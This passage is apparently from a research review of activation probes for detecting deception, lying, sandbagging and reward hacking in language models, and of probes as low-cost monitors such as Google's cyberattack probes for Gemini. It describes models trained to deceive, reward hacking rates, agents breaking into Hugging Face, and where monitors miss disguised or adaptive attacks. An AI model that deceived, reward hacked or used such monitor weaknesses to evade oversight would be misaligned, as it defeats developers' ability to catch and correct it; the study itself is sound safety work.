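| A dataset where sales talk is equally common in both | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |
| A dataset where most of the salesmen are honest | 20% | 80% | 20% | 0.20 |

If the researcher gave each reply a random label as a control, a probe would score 50% on new replies. The sales-talk probe would therefore have a selectivity of 40 points, although it can't detect lying. The held-out test doesn't expose the problem either, because the cue is as useful there as in training.

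The last row also shows why an AUROC far below 0.5 is informative. The probe learned something whose relation to the label is reversed in the new data.

### Random labels by position

A control task can still be useful if the researcher attaches the random labels to a suspected cue, as *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* does for models' written reasoning. The researchers copied the activation at one position in the reasoning into a second run, in which the model had to answer the same question directly. They labelled the activation "recovering" if the second run gave the right answer and "failed" if it didn't. Linear probes learned to predict these labels on 25 tasks.

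Activations from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could do fairly well just by detecting how far the reasoning had got. The researchers used two controls to measure this:

- **Random label per position:** every activation at the same position gets the same random label, so all the 12th tokens might be "recovering" and all the 13th tokens "failed". A probe can learn these labels only by working out the position.
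- **Shuffled labels within each position:** the real labels are redistributed among activations at the same position. If 30% of the 12th tokens were recovering, 30% still are, but at random. The best a probe can do is learn each position's success rate.

The table gives the average AUROC on questions that the probe had not seen in training.

| Model | Real labels | Random label per position | Shuffled within position |
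|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 |

The activations do reveal position to some extent, but predicting from each position's success rate scores only 0.03 to 0.05 above guessing, so most of the probes' performance must come from something else. That could still be another cue, such as the kind of word at that position, because these controls test only for position.

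Probes trained on one task and tested on another averaged 0.663 for Llama and 0.630 for Qwen, so some of what they learned was shared between tasks, but much of it was not. The weights also depended on the training questions. The researchers trained five versions of each Llama probe on overlapping sets of questions and compared the two least similar versions. The median cosine similarity was 0.82 for the weights and 0.99 for the difference of means, where 1 means the same direction.

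### What a word counter can do

A classifier that uses only the words in a text is a simple baseline for checking whether a probe relies on cues in the wording. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) used one in *False Sense of Security* to test probes that detect harmful requests. They trained each probe on one collection of harmless prompts and one of harmful prompts, and it scored above 98% on held-out prompts from the same collections. A naive Bayes classifier, which counts how often each word or short phrase occurs in each class, scored between 84% and 100% on the same collections, and usually above 95%.

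This comparison shows that wording alone is nearly enough to separate the harmful prompts from the harmless ones, but the probes might still have relied on something other than wording. Wang and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o replace the harmful content while keeping the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of the new prompts as harmless. They also wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of a set of harmless questions containing alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process".

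When GPT-4o reworded the cleaned prompts, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had been responding to phrasing typical of harmful instructions. However, a probe that classified all unfamiliar wording as harmless would give the same result, and some of their probes came close to doing that. In tests on new datasets, one trained on Gemma-3-27B detected none of the harmful prompts in HarmBench and 1.2% of those in AdvBench, but correctly classified 90% of a set of harmless prompts. Rewording harmful prompts in the same way and testing the probes on them would help separate the two explanations.

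The near-zero scores could also come partly from a badly placed cut-off. Computing AUROC on the new harmful and harmless prompts together would show whether the probes still ranked most of the harmful ones above the harmless ones.

Making the replies identical doesn't always remove cues to the label. EleutherAI paired 120 trivia questions with the same reply, "I'm sorry, I don't know the answer to that one." In earlier trials, Gemma-3-27B had answered half of the questions correctly every time and the other half incorrectly every time, so the reply was false for the half it had answered correctly. Three language models given only the text could partly tell which replies were false, with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76, probably by using the question's difficulty. The label was even easier to predict from whether a small judge model could answer the question, with an AUROC of about 0.82. A probe on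 Gemma could also use difficulty, without detecting anything about the denial.

### From one dataset to another

Testing a probe on a different dataset can expose cues that nobody thought to control for. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probes did well on this test with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but a replication on five Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters got much worse results. Its probes had an average AUROC of about 0.9 when trained and tested on the same dataset, but only 0.468 over 30 combinations of model, training set and a different test set.

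The probes trained on role-play did worst on deliberate underperformance, with AUROCs between 0.157 and 0.273. The role-play examples are free-form conversations and the underperformance examples are multiple-choice answers, so a format-related cue may have reversed. The 70-billion-parameter model wrote all the replies, and a smaller model processing another model's lie may not represent it as a lie. The replication therefore doesn't show how well probes would detect the smaller models' own deception.

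Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, got a less extreme result from the same datasets. On Llama-3.1-8B, their role-play probe scored 0.606 on deliberate underperformance, compared with 0.157 in the replication. One difference is that they used layer 15 of 32, which earlier work had found best for transfer, while the replication used a layer about a quarter of the way through the model. A gap this large suggests that even a reversal may depend on details of the method.

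Liars' Bench (2025) tests transfer across a wider range of lies, grouped by the model's reason for lying and by what the lie is about. It found that detectors often failed when moved from one group to another. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) tested seven kinds of probe on four of the original benchmark's datasets, using a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. They trained most of the probes on the benchmark's usual training examples plus 1,000 examples of fabrication, omission and exaggeration.

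The table gives the AUROC of logistic regression at two depths and of a more flexible probe that also uses products of coordinates. The last column is for probes trained on half of each test dataset and tested on the other half.

| What the model lies about | Linear, 20% depth | Linear, 66% depth | With products, 66% depth | Trained on the same dataset, 66% depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own identity | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
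| Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| The answer to a hazardous multiple-choice question | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Whether it knows how to do something dangerous | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.95 |

No depth worked best for every dataset, and the more flexible probe was usually no better than the linear one. The probes in the last column read the activations after a follow-up question, so their scores are not a perfect ceiling. Those scores also don't show that the model represents lying, because a probe trained on the same dataset can use any cue in it. The lower score on multiple-choice questions may partly reflect wrong labels, since Cooney and colleagues found problems with that dataset's answer key.

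The most extreme scores are for models that deny having dangerous knowledge. Moustafa and colleagues suggest that the model represents such denials in the opposite way to plain fabrications. They also acknowledge that their training and test data differ greatly, which may be the simpler explanation. A false denial in this dataset resembles the polite refusals that chatbots learn to give, so a probe that associates cautious replies with honesty would score these lies as honest. Low scores on this test aren't specific to Mistral, since they report that an earlier probe on Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.12.

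Adding a follow-up question did not solve the transfer problem. Apollo Research, the organisation behind Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' work, had trained a probe on the activations after the question "Was your last response deceptive?" and the answer "No". It distinguished deceptive replies from ordinary chat almost perfectly, but Moustafa and colleagues' version scored only between 0.12 and 0.55 on the Liars' Bench datasets.

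### When truth and the expected answer coincide

*The Truth Was Never Gone*, published in September 2026, proposes that a truth probe may score far below chance on a deceptive model even if the model has not learned to hide the truth. In its experiments, the prompt gives the model a secret bit (0 or 1). The model is supposed to report the correct bit to an ally and the opposite bit to a rival.

| Who is asking | Secret bit | Expected answer |
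|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |

For allies, the secret bit and the expected answer are always the same. A researcher who trains a probe only on conversations with allies would get exactly the same probe whether the intended target was the truth or the expected answer. The study calls this "perfect aliasing". For rivals the two are always opposite, which gives an exact rule for the same probe's scores:

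AUROC for the expected answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth

The main experiment used a Gemma-2-9B model that had been rewarded for deceiving rivals and did so every time. To keep the probe from reading the next token, the prompt assigned two new letters to the values 0 and 1 in each trial. At the final layer, probes trained only on trials with allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the truth when tested on trials with rivals and, by the rule above, 0.994 for the expected answer. Probes trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 for the truth on the same activations, so a linear probe could still read the secret bit.

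This resembles Bürger and colleagues' finding about negated statements, except that the reversal comes from a rival asking rather than from the word "not". If the ally-only probe gives more weight to the expected answer than to the truth, it will rank the rival examples backwards. At earlier layers it ranked them correctly, probably because the model had not yet computed its answer.

Aliasing makes such a reversal possible but doesn't guarantee it. Two other models gave rivals the same answer regardless of the secret bit. Ally-only probes on these models scored 0.815 and 0.969 at predicting the truth, so they had not simply learned the expected answer.

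Retraining a probe for each experiment can also create misleading differences. The study gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 instructions for dealing with rivals and trained a new ally-only probe for each. The new probes' AUROCs on rivals ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A single ally-only probe, trained under another instruction and then left unchanged, scored at least 0.875 every time. Under one instruction, both the new probe and the unchanged one classified every ally example correctly, but on the same rival examples the new probe scored 0.080 and the unchanged one scored 0.986. Anyone who saw only the lower score might have concluded that the instruction had removed information about truth from the activations.

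Training on both allies and rivals is a clear repair in this game, but the evidence has several limits:

- The mixed training set had about twice as many examples as the ally-only set, and the study did not compare sets of equal size.
- The prompt stated the secret bit, so the probe may have read a copy of the prompt. In a harder version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. Mixed probes on Gemma scored at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 in later layers, which is evidence against simple copying. But in this version, no model deceived rivals reliably.
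- Mixed probes trained on stated bits scored as low as 0.282 on the queue version, so mixed training did not produce a general truth detector.
- Adding the mixed probe's direction to the activations of the model that always deceived rivals produced at most 2 truthful answers in 1,000, so there is little sign that the model relied on it.

A company would also need labelled examples of its model deceiving someone, and it may not have any until it catches the model doing so.

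### Separating the cue from the label

Many deception probes have a similar ambiguity because their labels record which instruction the model received. If the model writes its own replies to equal numbers of honest and deceptive instructions, the instruction matches what the model did in

½ × (share of honest replies under the honest instruction + share of lies under the deceptive one)

of cases. With 90% honest replies and 80% lies, for example, the match is 85%. A probe can then do well by detecting the instruction, and fail when a model lies without being told to.

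For one of its competition probes, EleutherAI gave the model the same instruction to lie in both classes, so the instruction could not be used to tell them apart. The probe's direction was the difference between the average activations when the model lied and when it stayed honest despite the instruction.

Natarajan and colleagues kept the contrasting instructions but tried to match them to the kind of deception they wanted to detect. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, compared with 2.7% for the choice of layer and 2.5% for the choice of training facts. They then wrote instructions for particular kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and dishonesty under pressure. The table compares the original instructions with the best of these new ones on three of their ten test sets.

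| Test set | Original instructions | Best specific instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Identity lies from Liars' Bench | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Deliberate underperformance | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Known facts from the MASK honesty test | 0.374 | 0.697 |

The average gain over the ten datasets was 0.108. Part of this gain comes from choosing the best of many probes after seeing their scores on the test set, which a developer facing an unfamiliar kind of deception couldn't do. The probes also scored far below those trained on each test dataset, which reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that developers should build specialised probes for the deception that worries them most.

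Varying the style of the training text had a larger effect. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The probes scored at least 0.998 on ordinary text but failed when the style changed. After training on text in several styles, probes for the 4-billion and 27-billion-parameter models averaged at least 0.979 on styles they had not seen. The extra training data also removed the earlier pattern in which larger models seemed more fragile.

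These results show that a probe can learn to ignore style, but not that it can detect a new kind of lie. Kumar also found that probes transferred poorly between kinds of deception, and that the choice of layer did not explain the failure.

### Selecting parts of the activation

Yoo and Skapars kept the training examples the same but limited which parts of the activation a probe could use. They computed the first 100 principal components of the activations on the role-play data, then searched for a small subset that would help a probe transfer. They trained a probe on each candidate subset using only role-play data, but tested it on labelled examples from the target dataset. The selected subsets averaged 8 to 15 components. On the two harder datasets, the resulting probes did nearly as well as probes trained on the target data.

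The role-play data therefore contained enough information to find a direction that transferred, but ordinary training put too much weight on other features. The components the original probe weighted most heavily transferred no better than the full activation.

Using target labels to choose the components defeats much of the purpose, so Yoo and Skapars also tried a method that doesn't use those labels. For each component, they gave a language model the role-play examples that scored highest and lowest. The model described the difference and rated how likely it was to matter in other settings. They kept the 19 components with the best ratings.

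| Target dataset | Full activation | Chosen by the language model | Chosen with target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports about insider trading | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Deliberate underperformance | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

The language model's choices closed about 78% of the gap between the first and last columns for insider trading ((0.881 − 0.706) / (0.929 − 0.706)) and only 25% for deliberate underperformance. The method is promising because it needs no new labels, but Yoo and Skapars tested it on only one model and one training dataset.

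Moustafa and colleagues tried a more general way of separating features, a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. On Gemma-2-27B, probes on these features transferred about as badly as probes on the original activations.

### Narrow data or linear probes

Kumar blames narrow training data for the probes' fragility and rejects the idea that a single direction captures deception. In those experiments, one dimension gave an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.80, and five or more recovered the signal. This is evidence against steering or monitoring with one dimension that a researcher picked in advance. It isn't evidence against linear probes, which can combine thousands of dimensions into a single weighted sum and had already scored 0.998 on ordinary text.

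Other evidence suggests that linearity is not the main problem. Yoo and Skapars found linear probes that transferred well, and Moustafa and colleagues gained little from adding products of coordinates. Hopkins and colleagues' fine-tuned lie detectors, which can learn far more complex rules than a linear probe, also transferred poorly. Their success depended on how similar the training and test examples looked. A detector trained on models denying one ability also worked on models deliberately choosing bad chess moves, but training on factual lies did not help with role-play.

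But more varied data doesn't always help. When Hopkins and colleagues combined several kinds of lie in training, transfer did not improve, and most of the gain on familiar kinds came from the first 400 examples. In Moustafa and colleagues' experiments, training on fabrications, omissions and exaggerations together was not the best choice for any test dataset. By contrast, Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes kept improving with more data.

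The difference may be whether the added examples break the link between a cue and the label. If lies contain sales talk in one dataset and stage directions in another, a probe trained on both can learn to flag either cue and still fail on a third dataset. Hollinsworth and colleagues' balanced follow-up answers avoid this because neither "Yes" nor "No" predicts the label. Style-varied training probably works the same way if each style occurs equally often in lies and honest replies.

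This approach requires researchers to know which cues to separate from the label. EleutherAI tried more than ten linear probes during the lie-detection competition and later ran five of them on 28 test sets with 6,168 examples in total. Each did very well on some sets but ranked the examples in at least one other set backwards by a statistically significant margin. The final competition entry used only one linear probe, and only for conversations where the model had used tools and made no factual claim that the text-based judge could check.

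Reversing the sign of a probe with an AUROC of 0.2 would raise its AUROC to 0.8. But the same probe may work correctly elsewhere, so a researcher would need labelled examples from each new setting to know when to reverse it.

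## Probes as low-cost monitors

A company that runs a chatbot may want a probe only to warn it when a user asks for help with a cyberattack or when an agent cheats at its task. For that, it may not need to know what the probe's success shows about the model. Probes suit this purpose because the model already computes its activations while processing the conversation, so checking every reply adds very little computation.

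An activation in Llama-3.3-70B has 8,192 coordinates, so a linear probe on one layer takes about 16,000 multiplications and additions per token. The full model takes about 140 billion, roughly two for each of its 70 billion weights. Having a second model of the same size read every conversation could double the computation. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) estimates that using a probe instead reduces the computation for monitoring by about six orders of magnitude. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) estimates a reduction by a factor of more than 10,000.

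Reading everything with a language model can be expensive. After OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the evaluation group METR used AI to go through about 1,300 transcripts and many files. Hall and Thompson (2026) report in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* that this took roughly $400,000 in API credits. A probe could have helped METR decide what to read first, but it could not have replaced the investigation, because it outputs a score rather than an account of what happened.

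Probes have some less obvious drawbacks. The software that runs large models is built for speed, and engineers have to modify it to extract the activations. Goodfire's *Interpretability infra at frontier scale* describes how the company, which builds interpretability tools, modified an inference server to do this for a trillion-parameter model. Customers who use a model through its provider's interface usually can't see the activations. A probe is also specific to one model, so the developer has to retest it, and perhaps retrain it, whenever the model changes.

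### Which objections matter to a monitor

A probe used only as a monitor just has to predict well on the data it will run on, so some of the older objections to probing matter much less.

Hewitt and Liang worried that a probe might learn the task by itself, but that is acceptable in a monitor as long as it works on new text. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe design from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on validation data. They also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs, to try about 2,500 designs. This searching would make a probe's score hard to interpret as evidence about what Gemini represents, but it is a normal way to build a classifier.

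It also matters less whether the model uses the information, because a direction that plays no part in producing harmful answers can still predict them. This matters more when users try to evade the monitor. If the harmful answer doesn't depend on the direction, a user may find a wording that lowers the probe's score and still gets the answer.

If the property can already be identified from the words of a conversation, the probe may still work, but the developer should check whether a simple text classifier would detect it equally well.

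Distribution shift is a more serious problem in monitoring than in research, because a developer can't choose what users write the way a researcher chooses test sentences. The developer also has to fix a cut-off in advance, so a high AUROC is not enough, and the behaviour that most needs catching may be extremely rare.

### A million replies and 100 lies

Suppose a chatbot writes a million replies, 100 of them deceptive, and a probe flags 95% of the deceptive replies and 1% of the rest.

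real catches = 0.95 × 100 = 95

false alarms = 0.01 × 999,900 ≈ 10,000

Fewer than one flag in 100 is correct. To make about half of the flags correct, the developer would have to cut the false-positive rate to about 0.01% without missing any more true cases. Raising the threshold normally causes the probe to miss some.

A false-alarm rate that low is also hard to measure. To be reasonably confident that the rate was below 0.01%, a developer would need about 30,000 honest replies, similar to real traffic, without a single false alarm. If the true rate were 0.01%, the chance of seeing no false alarms in that many replies would be 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%.

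The 10,000 false alarms would be intolerable if each one blocked a customer's request, but more acceptable if each one only triggered a closer check. That would add 10,000 checks, 1% of the number needed to check everything.

### Passing doubtful cases to a larger model

This two-stage arrangement is called a cascade. In the example, suppose a language model rereads every flagged reply, confirms 90% of the real catches and wrongly confirms 1% of the false alarms. That leaves about 86 real catches and 100 false alarms. But replies that the probe wrongly flags may also look suspicious to the language model. If it wrongly confirmed 20% of the false alarms, 2,000 would remain.

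Kramár and colleagues use two cut-offs:

- below the lower cut-off, accept the prompt
- above the upper cut-off, flag it
- between the two, ask the language model

The larger model never sees a case that scores below the lower cut-off, so it can't correct the probe's most confident misses.

McKenzie and colleagues built a cascade to detect high-stakes conversations, such as those about medical or investment decisions, in which the model's answer could have serious consequences. They generated training conversations with GPT-4o and removed those that a word-counting classifier could identify from a few words. Their main probe reads one layer of Llama-3.3-70B and learns how much weight to give each token. On six datasets, mostly of real conversations, it averaged an AUROC above 0.91.

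At a false-positive rate of 1%, however, the best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes conversations, compared with 55% for the best language model. McKenzie and colleagues concluded that neither should be used alone where a false alarm directly affects users. Real traffic would probably be even harder to classify, because they discarded the conversations that GPT-4o rated as ambiguous.

The cascade sent a fixed share of conversations to a language model, choosing those whose probe scores were closest to the median, and averaged the two scores. With a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama as the second stage, running it on 40% of the conversations worked as well as running it on all of them. Adding a small language model that performed worse than the probe also improved the results, apparently because the two made different mistakes.

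Choosing cases near the median probe score suits these tests because half the conversations were high-stakes, so the median falls roughly between the two groups. If only one conversation in 10,000 were high-stakes, the median would fall in the middle of the ordinary ones, and the language model would mostly check those. Two cut-offs chosen for the expected traffic avoid this problem.

The probe also had some familiar weaknesses. It classified a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but not after the researchers removed the word "emergency". Retraining with 32 labelled conversations from a new setting, half of them high-stakes, improved the probe, and with more conversations it outperformed prompting Llama-3.3-70B. This kind of retraining may be harder for a deception probe, because a developer can easily find 16 conversations about medical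 advice but may not have 16 verified examples of its model deceiving someone.

### Google's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues wanted to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, which can closely resemble legitimate questions from people defending their systems. Their findings informed the probes Google has deployed on user-facing versions of Gemini.

Long prompts were the hardest part. The researchers hid harmful requests in large amounts of computer code, making prompts of up to about a million tokens. At that length, a short request barely changes the average of the token scores, and if the highest score is used instead, any one of hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens can cause a false alarm. The chosen design takes a weighted average of the scores over each run of ten tokens and uses the highest of these averages.

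The table gives error rates in percent for four probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a monitor. The disguised attacks are harmful requests that another Gemini model rewrote as part of a story.

| Monitor | False alarms: short coding prompts | False alarms: long prompts | Missed: short attacks | Missed: long attacks | Missed: disguised attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average score | 1.1 | 0.5 | 13.7 | 99.1 | 47.6 |
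| Attention, weighted average | 0.3 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 87.9 | 43.4 |
| Highest token scores | 0.3 | 7.8 | 15.3 | 0.4 | 44.8 |
| Highest ten-token average | 0.7 | 1.2 | 8.6 | 3.0 | 42.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3 | 0.7 | 8.6 | 6.1 | 20.7 |

The two averaging probes performed reasonably well on short prompts but missed nearly every long attack, a failure that tests on short prompts alone would not have revealed. The chosen probe fixed most of this without any long training examples, which matters because training on long prompts cost 22 times as much.

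The chosen probe still missed twice as many disguised attacks as Flash did. It also missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns, while Flash missed 14%. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

They set each cut-off by counting a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare. A false alarm on a harmless security question counted less than half as much as a missed attack. On short questions of this kind, the chosen probe raised false alarms 7% of the time and Flash 14%.

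With errors weighted this way, the chosen probe had an overall error of 2.64% and Flash 2.04%. (The paper's text says that another of its probes beat every language model, but its table lists that probe's error as 2.50%, higher than Flash's.) A cascade of the two had a lower error than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, although the uncertainty ranges for the errors overlap. The probe sent about 8% of the prompts to Flash, but the cost was probably less than 8% of Flash's because those prompts were shorter than average.

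According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*, Anthropic's probes read every layer and cover both the prompt and the model's reply, while Google's read a single layer and cover only the prompt. Anthropic's probes target chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and did well when testers tried to get past them. Both systems monitor for misuse by people rather than misbehaviour by the model.

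### Plain probes against sparse autoencoders

Simple probes also became more attractive in 2025 because sparse autoencoders, a more elaborate alternative, did poorly against them. Sparse autoencoders had seemed well suited to detection because, if each learned feature stands for a recognisable concept, a classifier that uses only the relevant features should need less data and be less likely to rely on accidental cues.

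In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification datasets, mainly with Gemma-2-9B. They fitted logistic regression to the features that differed most between the two classes, and compared it with logistic regression and four other standard methods on the original activations. The feature-based probes performed best on only 2.2% of datasets. On average, they also gave no meaningful advantage when training examples were scarce, when one class was much rarer than the other, or when some labels were wrong.

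They often did worse when the text changed. One feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 in French translation. The feature had an accurate description, "mentions of living rooms", but it responded mainly to the English words.

The result also depended on whether both methods could use the same tokens. Both initially read only the last token. When the feature-based probes could use every token, their win rate rose to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes could too. Kantamneni and colleagues think weak baselines may explain an earlier report in favour of sparse autoencoders.

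Sparse autoencoder features come with descriptions, which can help researchers find problems in a dataset. In one dataset of human and AI writing, a feature for punctuation showed that the AI texts were more likely to end with a full stop. But the researchers could find the same problem by running the ordinary probe on a large collection of text and looking at where it scored highest. Goodfire staff discussed similar disappointments with using sparse autoencoders for practical detection work on the Latent Space podcast.

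### Catching reward hacking

A model is reward hacking when it earns a high score in a way its developers didn't intend, for example by finding the answer key. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (September 2026) reports reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts by three leading open-weight models on three sets of agent tasks. The paper's examples of reward hacking include recalling a solution from memory and reasoning about hidden tests, so a stricter definition might give lower rates.

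At these rates, the base-rate problem disappears. If half of all attempts involve reward hacking and a probe has 95% detection and 1% false positives, about 99% of its flags are correct, compared with less than 1% for the same probe in the deception example.

Goodfire's method starts with a direction computed as a difference of means from simple synthetic examples of code. The researchers checked what this direction meant by looking for internet text that scored highly along it. They found a passage about manufacturers designing computers to do well on speed tests, and another about an AI system that cheated by hiding information in an image. Neither passage is code, so the direction seems to track something more general than a quirk of the training examples.

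However, both passages are about cheating, and their writers weren't cheating. The probe might also flag an agent that notices a shortcut and decides not to take it, much as some deception probes respond to honest talk about lying. Testing it on agents that discuss a shortcut and then do the task properly would help show whether it detects cheating or just discussion of cheating. Still, Goodfire reports that its probes generalise well beyond their training data and catch some hacks that language models miss when reading the agent's reasoning.

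A probe isn't always worth using, even though it takes little compute. *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* concludes that probes contribute little when the cheating can be verified. They are more likely to be useful where no direct check exists. For agents, *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* argues that activations alone are not enough, and that a monitor should also consider what the environment allows the agent to do.

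Training can also change a model after someone has built a monitor for it. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Qu (2026) built a monitor on an early version of a coding model, using a low-dimensional summary of how the model's activations change as it writes. Reinforcement learning then made reward hacking more common, and the unchanged monitor still detected it in the later version. This is encouraging for developers who update their models often, though the study covers only one coding model and its monitor is more complex than a linear probe. Using the monitor's verdicts in training is riskier, because the model can learn to misbehave in ways the monitor doesn't detect, as Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) explain about monitors in general in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*.
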